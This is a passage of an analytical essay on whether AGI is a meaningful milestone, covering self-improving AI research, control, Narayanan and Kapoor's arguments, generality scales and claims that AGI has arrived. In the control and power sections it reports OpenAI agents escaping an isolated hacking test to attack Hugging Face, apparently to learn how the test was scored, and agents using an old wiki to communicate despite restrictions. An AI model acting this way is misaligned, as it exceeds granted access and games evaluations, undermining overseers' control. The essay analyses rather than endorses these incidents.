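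METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, so further acceleration over the next year seems more likely than not. There is little evidence about what happens after that. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, warns that an extreme explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

### Control

Good's condition about docility raises a different worry. An operator who gives a machine a goal usually has some ways of reaching it in mind and forbids a few others. This is easy with a chess program, which can only make chess moves. A system that can plan across many domains has more options at every step. With 3 options at each step, there are 243 possible five-step plans. With 30, there are 24.3 million, and the operator will have thought of very few of them.

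As with Descartes's tools, this arithmetic only shows that listing every case fails. An operator can restrict a machine by a general rule, such as cutting it off from the internet, without foreseeing anything it might do there. But the restriction then has to hold against a system that may know a lot about computer security. In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. That was relevant to doing well on the test, but no one had intended the agents to do well that way. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI afterwards paused some training.

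One incident cannot show that the danger grows with breadth, and a system can find a route without having the power to follow it. But companies now use so many agents that people supervise little of their work. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August 2026. According to Raj, an automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a sample of a billion. The company's systems also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people looked at about 50 of the most urgent.

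Feedback would make this harder. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that if each model helps to produce the next one sooner, people have less time to check that the new model is safe before it starts work on its own successor. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore want companies to track both how much of the research AI does and whether oversight keeps up. They argue that ordinary capability tests may not reveal either.

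### Dangerous systems that are not general

None of these mechanisms clearly requires a general system. Good assumed a machine that surpasses people at everything, but his argument relies only on its skill at designing machines. If AI research made up 50 of 1,000 cognitive tasks, a system that did those 50 superbly and failed at all the others would have a breadth of 0.05, yet it could drive the whole feedback loop. It could not comfort a patient or argue about free will, and its successors might also lack those abilities unless its owners asked for them.

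Feedback may become dangerous before a system can do all of AI research. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate this research before fully automating it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for such acceleration, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

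A catastrophe in biology or computer security would not require a machine that can do most of what people do. A program that only designed proteins might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and one that only found flaws in software might help someone shut down a power grid. But a general system might change little for a while. If it matched people at most tasks but cost $10,000 an hour to run, hardly anyone would use it in place of an accountant.

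Defenders of the view can grant all this and still think generality special. Each of the narrow dangers is limited by the people needed to carry it out. Someone using the protein program would also have to obtain materials, work safely in a laboratory and avoid attention, and few people have both the skills and the wish to do such harm. A general system could supply the missing skills in biology, computer security, AI research and everything else. Societies that had been protected by the scarcity of experts would lose that protection in every field at once, which no narrow system could cause.

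This is a good reply, but it requires a more capable system than the definition of the threshold does. A machine that matched typical adults at most cognitive tasks would not remove a shortage of virologists, because that would take a specialist's expertise. Being able to do most tasks may not be enough either. By Amdahl's law, the few tasks a system can't do set the limit, and if those are the ones that guard against disaster, the protection remains. The bottlenecks would also disappear one at a time, rather than together, if the system's abilities developed unevenly.

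AI research might well be among the first kinds of work to be automated, since it consists largely of coding and experiments with measurable results, the sort of work on which METR found the acceleration. An automated researcher could then build the system that matches people at everything else. In that case, the feedback that Good expected from a general machine would begin before that machine existed and would help produce it. The Indian Express notes that people treat recursive self-improvement as a key indicator of AGI, but here it would appear in a system that was not yet AGI and would be a sign that AGI might be coming.

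## The view that it is a matter of degree and no milestone

If AI can speed up its own development before any system counts as AGI, the arrival of AGI may matter less than people expect. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think it will hardly matter. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they argue that no level of capability will suddenly change what AI systems are like or how they affect the world. In their view, businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced that it had built AGI.

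### The contrast with the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor think the Manhattan Project is a misleading comparison for AGI, although AI companies pursue AGI much as the project pursued the atomic bomb. They expect AGI to lack the two properties that made the bomb a good milestone, which were observable success and immediate effects. An explosion shows clearly that the device works, and the use of the bomb contributed to a quick end to the war and then changed world politics.

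To assess whether AGI would be observable, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reaction to o3, a newly released OpenAI model trained to search the web and use other tools while reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, but other people saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the two sides had different kinds of work in mind. The same abilities can be almost good enough for one occupation and nowhere near good enough for another. At the time, for example, nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, a task most people find trivial.

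Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine a much better system of the same design, one that always finds the right web page and can download and run any code it needs. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat everyone, although language models themselves play mediocre chess. It would arguably meet several definitions of AGI, but it could not learn from experience. If one user taught it to work with a new software library, the next user would have to teach it again unless the company retrained the model. They expect it would fail badly at many real tasks, so the world could reach "AGI" without changing much.

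A defender of the milestone view can reasonably reply that such a system isn't AGI, because it doesn't match people at most cognitive tasks. But this reply requires a definition of AGI that excludes the system, and Narayanan and Kapoor think every family of definitions has a fatal flaw.

### What is wrong with the definitions

In "AGI Is Not a Milestone", Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the effects-based definition OpenAI adopted in 2018, which requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They like its focus on what matters but point out that it describes the state of the world rather than a property of a system. For instance, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which it shouldn't. No laboratory test could settle that, so people would learn whether a system met the definition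 only after years of using it.

Under definitions based on internal workings, a system must really understand, reason and learn as people do. Nobody can easily observe these things, and behavioural stand-ins such as the Turing test keep failing because engineers find ways to pass them without the human-like internals. Narayanan and Kapoor set these definitions aside for this reason, and because they expect AI to bring about considerable change before it resembles a person in every respect.

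The remaining evidence is behaviour, which is usually measured by benchmark scores. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defines human-machine parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can work towards such a target directly, and a system that reaches it need not be useful for anything else.

These flaws are real. The objection to benchmarks is partly an objection to bad benchmarks, so better ones may answer some of it. The objection to identifying AGI by its effects shows that nobody could certify AGI on the day of its release, but something important could still have happened that day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people might judge in retrospect that a system was AGI.

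### Diffusion

They argue against immediate effects on the grounds that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, is slow. Before a new model changes an industry, somebody has to build products around it, employers have to train staff and reorganise their work, and lawmakers and professions have to settle what they will allow. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, according to the AI Snake Oil essay, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent and was remarkable for how long it continued. As machines make some tasks cheap, workers also move to tasks that machines haven't taken over, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" keeps changing.

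Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to competition between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones in model capabilities. They doubted that any country could keep a lead for long, because hundreds of thousands of people know how the technology works. If the benefits take decades to arrive, a lead of a few months matters little, and the countries that gain most will be those that use AI well.

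The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a critic who grants that the economy as a whole still looks as one would expect with a "normal" general-purpose technology. But adoption inside AI companies has been nothing like the electrification of factories. At Anthropic, Claude's role in research grew greatly within months, although the agents' long waits for human input are the sort of bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

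The contrast arises because an AI company can be the first to use its own new model, without waiting for a finished product, a trained workforce or regulatory approval. Slow diffusion therefore does little to delay AI research, where feedback could matter most.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave reasons to doubt that AI would speed up its own development without limit, including the cost of computing, the need to collect data from people and the physical world, and researchers' habit of crowding into popular ideas. But they conceded that they could be wrong, and that self-improvement might then cause some discontinuities in AI's effects. They considered early warning systems for self-improvement important, but said a definition of AGI would not provide that warning, because AGI might arrive long before or long after self-improvement.

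METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled suggests that these bottlenecks are weaker than expected, though it does not establish a discontinuity. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, presents two case studies that point the other way. Both can be true, since agents may speed up well-defined work long before they can choose and complete a research project alone.

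### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a critical point after which people could no longer control AI. They think it confuses capability, the capacity to do specified tasks correctly, with power, the ability to change the surroundings. Capability belongs to the system, but power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists both in his description of "powerful AI". Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that somebody has to grant. The AI Snake Oil essay argues that however capable systems become, people can choose to keep them as supervised tools, and businesses will have strong incentives to do so.

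The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an awkward case for this argument. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI had made the models involved less likely to refuse hacking tasks, but that nobody had given them permission to attack another company.

An agent's power consists of what people grant it and what it can take. What it can take depends on its capability, because a system that is good at finding security flaws can gain access that its operators meant to withhold. The distinction between capability and power is still useful, but the two don't vary independently. As systems get better at computer security, people have to improve their defences to keep the same control over what those systems can access.

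One defence of Narayanan and Kapoor is that people designed the environment that failed. OpenAI chose the test and the safeguards, and stronger isolation might have held. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, took the incident as a reason for all companies to rethink how they secure agents, which is what someone who accepts the distinction would recommend. But the appeal to business incentives looks weaker, because those incentives apply most clearly to products, where customers leave if a product does damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated, and companies have good reasons to let models attempt dangerous things in evaluations.

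The incident also supports part of their argument. It happened without any agreement that the models were AGI, so a government waiting for someone to announce AGI would have been watching for the wrong event. But it also happened without diffusion, since one company ran one evaluation and the effects reached another company straight away. Slow adoption may protect an economy from a sudden shock, but it does little against harm that a single developer or attacker can cause.

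The critic in Narayanan and Kapoor's May essay takes roughly this position. He accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but argues that its emergent capabilities make its risks fundamentally different from those of earlier technologies, and that governments may need extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the drawbacks of such measures and prefer investing in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents.

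After the summer, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which discusses the Hugging Face attack alongside other incidents, such as agents using an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. They write that many AI safety researchers see these events mainly as a crisis of alignment, the problem of getting systems to pursue the aims people intend. They seek a middle ground between these researchers and cybersecurity specialists. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays up to August 2026, still includes their earlier *AGI is not a milestone* among the foundational ones.

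*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that some of their predictions about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will. If so, they underestimated those abilities, and their other predictions deserve less trust. But this would not show that any one level of ability is special.

### Five levels in place of two

Someone can reject the milestone without accepting any claim about diffusion or power, by replacing the division between narrow and general with a scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, treats generality as one of four properties of AI agents, alongside autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings) and goal complexity. It describes five levels of generality, not counting a zero for systems that can do nothing:

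| Level | What the system can do | Systems they rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| 2 | A family of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| 3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| 4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| 5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

The ratings date from early 2025 and cover models that companies have long since replaced. The scale is still a clear improvement, because it shows that a driving system and a game-playing program are not equally narrow. However, the threshold remains as one level among several, since a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks would sit at about level 4.

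The steps between levels are also unequal, so a rise of one level could be a small improvement or an enormous one. If human thinking divides into 100 domains, a system that handles three of them and a system that handles fifty are both at level 3. The first would need another 48 domains to reach level 4, while the second would need only one.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's other ratings give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools has the same generality as ChatGPT-3.5 but scores higher on the other three properties, partly because it was connected to a browser and other software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that a general technology changes a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions.

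But they also describe "phase shifts" in an agent's profile when developers add tools, memory or reasoning, and they warn that general-purpose agents can carry risks from one field to another, which specialised agents are unlikely to do. Their scale allows for abrupt changes and new kinds of problems at the upper levels.

### Human-level relative to what

A scale of generality still assumes that someone can say which tasks count and how much. *The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, makes this dependence explicit. It defines a system's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, with stated limits on computing, memory, time and tools. For a finite list of tasks this is

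*G* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where *pᵢ* is how well the system performs task *i* and *wᵢ* is that task's share of the total.

Consider a system that succeeds at 98 percent of tasks lasting an hour and 40 percent of tasks lasting a week. Its average success rate is 92.2 percent in an office where nine tasks in ten are short, and 86.4 percent where eight in ten are. If a system must average 90 percent to count as general, this one qualifies only in the first office. Majumdar concludes that a claim about AGI is undefined, not false, unless it states a distribution of tasks, and that "human-level" is a sociological comparison. People differ from one another, and all of them are adapted to a fairly narrow range of tasks.

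He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system lose its status as AGI. How worrying this is depends on what counts as a small change. Replacing 1 percent of the tasks can lower the average score by at most one percentage point, so only a system very close to the threshold is at risk. Slightly altering every task could lower the score much more, since a system might answer familiar questions correctly and fail when someone rewords them. That would be a serious defect, but testers would have to find it in a particular system, because it doesn't follow from the concept of generality.

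The natural response to Majumdar is to specify a distribution of tasks. One could start with the work that people are paid to do, then try other reasonable distributions and see whether the verdict changes. If a system passed under all of them, the dependence on a distribution would make no practical difference. His argument also applies to those who deny that AGI is a milestone. If "AGI" means nothing without a distribution of tasks, the prediction that AGI will have no immediate effect is equally incomplete.

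### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, rejects the human standard altogether. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that in December 2025 he said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence, and that people only feel general because they cannot see what they are unable to do. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory. He also invoked Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still can't do what any cat can. (Narayanan, who distrusts the idea of AGI for other reasons, has called the paradox "neither true nor useful".)

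Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns, but argued that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. He was also impressed that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, even if they play it imperfectly.

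LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026). They argued that even if the brain approximates a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem.

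Humans can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of sixty yes-or-no facts has 2⁶⁰ entries, and an arbitrary rule of this kind would take about 144 million gigabytes to store, which is more than any brain could learn. But most such rules have no pattern, so a machine could only store them too, and nobody would want it to. If generality required mastering all of these rules, nothing would be general, and the standard would not distinguish a person from a pocket calculator.

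Hassabis's standard has the opposite weakness, because a laptop with a suitable learning program might meet it given unlimited time and memory, however slowly it learned. Neither standard addresses the important difference that a person can learn contract law, carpentry and passable chess in one lifetime, while a calculator can't learn any of them. LeCun and his colleagues don't deny this, since they credit people with an incredible ability to adapt within the range of tasks humans evolved for.

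Their argument supports the "no milestone" view less than its language suggests. They want to replace AGI with a different goal, a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. The goal is at least as ambitious as AGI on most definitions, and reaching it would be a major milestone. The dispute with Hassabis also isn't mainly about current models. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both men had said at Davos that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

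### Gradual changes that matter

Narayanan and Kapoor see the difference as one of degree, but they still think AI could have large effects. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which set out their general view, counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that AI may do for cognitive work what earlier technologies did for mechanical work, but over decades rather than in a year or two. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that anything on the scale of electricity seems fairly abnormal, which is a fair point, though perhaps only about the word "normal".

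Their own example of the Industrial Revolution shows that gradual change without a milestone can still produce a difference in kind. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year hardly looks different from one year to the next. After 150 years it is about nineteen times as large, and most people do work that their ancestors had never heard of. Nobody could name the year in which it became an industrial society, yet few historians would describe it as just a larger farming society.

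The same could be true of a machine that learns one cognitive task after another, even if each gain is small. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that a company's announcement of AGI should not trigger anything by itself, but it still seems reasonable to plan for the level of ability the announcement would describe. Their proposal for early warning of self-improvement requires someone to decide how much automation of AI research justifies a warning, even if that automation increases a little every month.

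## The view that the threshold has already been crossed

Some researchers think AGI has already arrived, even though nobody can say when and people still disagree about whether it has. In their view, companies now sell generally intelligent systems, and critics deny this only because they hold machines to standards that humans would fail.

### ENIAC and the language models of 2023

The first prominent statement of this view was *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. They granted that language models such as ChatGPT and Claude invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. But they compared these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People still recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could follow loops and conditional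 instructions that earlier machines could not. They predicted that people would one day see the models of 2023 in the same way.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered the models general in the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input they accept, the languages they handle and the instructions they can follow. Their argument depends mostly on the instructions. A user can make up a task, such as finding "equiantonyms" (opposites with the same number of letters, like love and hate), and a model will attempt it from the description alone. Engineers choose a narrow system's tasks in advance, however many there are, but nobody had to anticipate this one. Researchers call this ability in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the text it is given, without being retrained.

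The ENIAC comparison supports the claim that the models are broad better than the claim that they have crossed the threshold. ENIAC only had to be able to run many kinds of program, whereas a system at the threshold has to match people at most cognitive tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded that the models were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors, although they could pass the examinations. So the breadth *B(t)* of the 2023 models was already large for a low bar *t*, but presumably much smaller for a bar set at the level of a competent adult.

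The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He placed the essay in a long line of premature claims and recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently once thought computer vision could be solved in a summer. That record is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show what a particular model can do.

### The *Nature* comment

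Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) went further in their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, claiming that current models match individual people. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields ranging from philosophy to machine learning. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, quoted by commenters on Daily Nous: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

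According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they think general intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth within them. A system doesn't have to be perfect or master everything, since no person meets those standards. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, for example, and nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they couldn't. The system also doesn't have to work like a human brain or surpass people. Chen thinks the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

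Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels of increasing difficulty:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They conclude that the best language models have reached the Turing-test and expert levels. They don't require the superhuman level, because almost no human would reach it. People also credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than an olympiad medal.

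This evidence leaves two gaps. Olympiads and doctoral problems are a small, academic sample of "almost all cognitive tasks", and a system might do very well on them and still run an office badly. The results also come from different systems. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, but an enhanced version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. To count as general, a single system must be able to do all of this. Newer models probably come closer, but each still has to be tested on the whole range.

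### Inference to the best explanation

Chen and colleagues draw their conclusion from the sample by inference to the best explanation, which means comparing the possible causes of some evidence and accepting the one that would explain it best. People routinely reason this way about each other. A teacher who hears a student answer one unexpected question after another concludes that the student understands the subject, without examining her brain. Chen and colleagues think that machines should be judged the same way, and that evidence accumulates even though no single test is decisive.

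Maudlin accepts that this is how people judge one another, but he thinks a good inference must use all the available information, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper in a grocery can recognise an apple at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if he knew that many people had spent years making things that look like apples. Similarly, it matters that a person answering questions has a normal human brain and no phone, and that a large team of engineers built the language model. Maudlin denies that taking this into account is a bias against machines.

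Bayes's rule shows how both sides can be partly right. Let *G* be the hypothesis that a candidate has the general ability, *R* the hypothesis that the candidate is only reproducing stored answers, and *E* a good examination result. Then

*P*(*G* | *E*) / *P*(*R* | *E*) = [*P*(*G*) / *P*(*R*)] × [*P*(*E* | *G*) / *P*(*E* | *R*)].

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds in favour of *G* are 20 to 1 for a human candidate and 1 to 20 for a model trained on much of the internet. If the questions and answers were already online, the result is equally likely under both hypotheses, say 0.9, and the odds don't change. As Maudlin argues, the same result then supports very different conclusions about the person and the machine. If the questions are new, and stored answers would succeed only one time in a hundred, the result multiplies the odds by 90 (0.9 / 0.01). The machine's odds rise to 4.5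 to 1, and a second, independent success raises them to 405 to 1.

Initial suspicion of machines is reasonable, but enough success on new problems should overcome it. It is difficult, however, to make sure that the problems are new. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already warned that a human who passes a good exam can usually do a range of related things, whereas developers often tune a model narrowly to the types of question on the exam. This weakens the argument that models exceed what anyone demands of people, because the same score means less when it comes from a model.

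### The look-up table

Maudlin's look-up table, an idea that the philosopher Ned Block made famous in 1981, would satisfy Chen and colleagues' starting definition without being intelligent. No number of new questions can answer this objection.

This seems right as an objection to the definition. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig recommend that anyone dissatisfied with a test amend it rather than add requirements about how the machine must work. That advice fails here because the table's makers can add the answers to the amended test. Chen and colleagues have the same problem when they reply to critics who think language models lack a model of the world. They hold that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, but a large enough table could answer questions about that too.

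The objection is much weaker against the inference. A detective can infer from footprints that somebody crossed the garden, even though a machine could have made the same prints. No one has built Block's table, and no one could, so it is a very poor explanation of why an actual model answers well. Maudlin replies that language models are themselves unintelligent systems with good outputs, but this assumes the point at issue, so he needs an independent reason to believe it. When a reader on Daily Nous asked him whether any performance could persuade him that a system unlike a human was intelligent, he said that output alone could not.

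### Whether only people are black boxes

Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and judge both by their output. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that engineers can already look inside the models. Nobody fully understands how a human mind produces its behaviour, but people designed the models and know that they work by statistical optimisation of next-word prediction. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, Vannacci argues, somebody would have to show that the mechanism could not fully account for what the system does.

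Engineers can know what they trained a model to do without knowing how it does it. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Researchers who look inside models have found some of the procedures that training produced. A commenter on Leiter Reports mentions circuits that help a model continue a pattern it meets for the first time in a prompt. They find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. This ability is modest, but nobody would have known to expect it from the phrase "next-word prediction".

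Vannacci's standard also seems impossible for any machine to meet. A complete account of how a physical system works will explain everything it does, whether or not the system is intelligent. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from the human case, so people don't have to meet the standard. But then he would be ruling machines out by definition, almost regardless of how they work.

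### Bodies

Some critics also object that general intelligence requires a body, which models lack. Chen and colleagues answer that people would still call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. They think the demand for a body reflects anthropocentric bias.

The philosopher Daniel Story found this puzzling. The comment defines general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, which is itself an anthropocentric standard, and some of those tasks require moving around and handling objects. An alien communicating by radio might be very intelligent without being able to do almost everything a human can. Chen and colleagues could reply that motor control isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for this exception.

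Whether physical tasks count can decide whether a model qualifies as AGI. Suppose that a list of 100 human tasks includes 20 that need a body, and that a model can do 76 of the other 80. It can do 95 percent of the tasks if the physical ones don't count and 76 percent if they do. If "almost all" means at least 90 percent, the model passes only when the physical tasks are left out. Leaving them out is defensible because people usually define AGI by cognitive tasks, but then it would be better to say that the definition excludes physical tasks than to accuse critics of bias.

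Will Conner, also writing on Daily Nous, suggested a better reason for requiring a body. Perhaps general intelligence depends on receiving feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, as Hawking had done all his life. However, software can also get feedback, as when an agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. Experiments could investigate whether such feedback can teach a system as much as living in the physical world does.

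### Goals

Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately whenever people ask and otherwise does nothing. They think such an oracle would be intelligent even though it had no goals of its own.

A contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion objected that general intelligence includes coping with new, open-ended situations where nobody has specified the task. A system that can't work out what is worth doing in such situations has only a large set of possible responses, and the user supplies the intelligence to choose among them. Moreover, the Greeks believed that the Oracle had divine purposes and chose to wait for questions.

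Another contributor answered that models which reason at length already set themselves subgoals and return to them when a strategy fails. He added that companies don't want products that develop unpredictable aims, so developers may have chosen not to give models their own goals, and that researchers have already studied agents that generate their own goals. The attack on Hugging Face supports his point about subgoals because nobody had asked for it, though it apparently still served a test that people had set. Current systems can evidently decide how to pursue a goal, but there is much weaker evidence that they choose their ultimate goals.

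AGI may not require a system to choose its own goals. An accountant who takes all her goals from her employer can still be generally intelligent. But she notices when an instruction no longer makes sense and asks whether to change it. A system that couldn't do this would fail at many long projects, so it would fall short of the definition in the comment even without an extra requirement about goals.

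### Learning

Children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi thinks this understates the difference, since an infant hears only a tiny fraction of what a model reads. She thinks the simplest explanation is that the infant recognises patterns while the model depends on the sheer quantity of data.

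The chess example works for a skill that a system already has, but less well for generality, which includes handling new tasks, where slow learning does limit a system. In-context learning is a partial answer, because a model trained on billions of sentences can learn an invented task from a single sentence. But that learning doesn't carry over to the next user, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the software library. And if intelligence is efficiency in learning, as Chollet proposes, the reply about the chess master fails outright, because the player who needed only one year showed more intelligence.

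### False statements

Models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which is called hallucination. Chen and colleagues say that this is becoming less common, and that people also confidently assert false memories. Freschi objects that models' mistakes are quite different in kind from people's, which is true, but they could still do equal damage.

Another Daily Nous reader pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out. Suppose she answers 100 questions, gets ten wrong, and marks 20 answers as doubtful, including nine of the wrong ones. Someone who checks those 20 is left with one error. If a model gets only five wrong but marks none, its user has to check nearly all 100 answers to be sure of doing as well. So the model could be more accurate than the professor and still be much harder to rely on.

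Some evidence suggests that models do worse in this respect. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident rating. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that similar answers can come from different processes, and that behavioural similarity alone gives no insight into those processes. But the experiment found the difference by measuring behaviour, since it recorded confidence as well as ratings. This tends to support Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's advice to improve the tests.

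### Whether AGI has been redefined

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a short version in *Nature*, mainly object that the comment reaches its conclusion by weakening the definition of AGI. They write that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that success on a fixed set of tests was never enough. In their view, current models fall short of that standard because they lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to formulate their problems and correct their work. They also cite a medical study in which models stayed accurate even when questions lacked important information, which suggests that the models were using shortcuts. The same models became unstable after minor changes to the material.

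The history of the term only partly supports them. Goertzel required self-understanding and Gubrud required machines that could replace people in industry and war, and both demands go beyond passing examinations. But there was never a single original standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula, which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their reliance on it is hard to reconcile with their other argument, that behaviour is not enough, because the formula defines intelligence by behaviour and doesn't mention how a system achieves its goals.

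Their economic evidence is weaker than the medical study, which bears on whether the models have the ability or only appear to. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Slow adoption could produce such a figure even if the systems were very capable, and Chen and colleagues deny in any case that profitability is part of intelligence.

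### Disagreements about facts and about the word

One way to separate the disputes is to drop the words "AGI" and "intelligence" and see what the two sides still disagree about. Almost no disagreement about bodies remains, because both sides accept that a language model has no limbs and that Hawking was brilliant. They differ over which tasks the definition should count. Both sides also accept that models need far more text than children do, but they disagree about whether slow learning should count against the resulting ability.

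Other disputes are factual and remain after the change of vocabulary. They include whether models keep their accuracy when someone rewords a medical question, whether they can tell which of their own answers are unreliable, and whether they can run a project for months and revise its aims sensibly. Tests can settle these questions for a particular model, but the answers go out of date when a better model appears. Much of the evidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite concerns models from 2025 or earlier.

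Maudlin's and Vannacci's arguments mix a question of fact with claims about what the word "intelligence" requires. How a model produces its answers is a question of fact, and researchers are gradually finding out more about it. The claims about the word are Maudlin's view that no output could be enough and Vannacci's view that a sufficient mechanical explanation leaves no room for intelligence.

The blog post *Turing cycles* treats human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. That seems right about the title, but a vague title doesn't make the factual questions vague.

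Some people who think AGI has arrived also offer psychological explanations for why others disagree. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list attachment to rival theories, a wish to keep humans special, worry about the economy and healthy scepticism about the tests. Belkin, who co-wrote the comment, compares the resistance to the reception of Copernicus and Darwin. Such motives are probably common, but they don't show that the critics are wrong, and people who announce AGI can have motives too.

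### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

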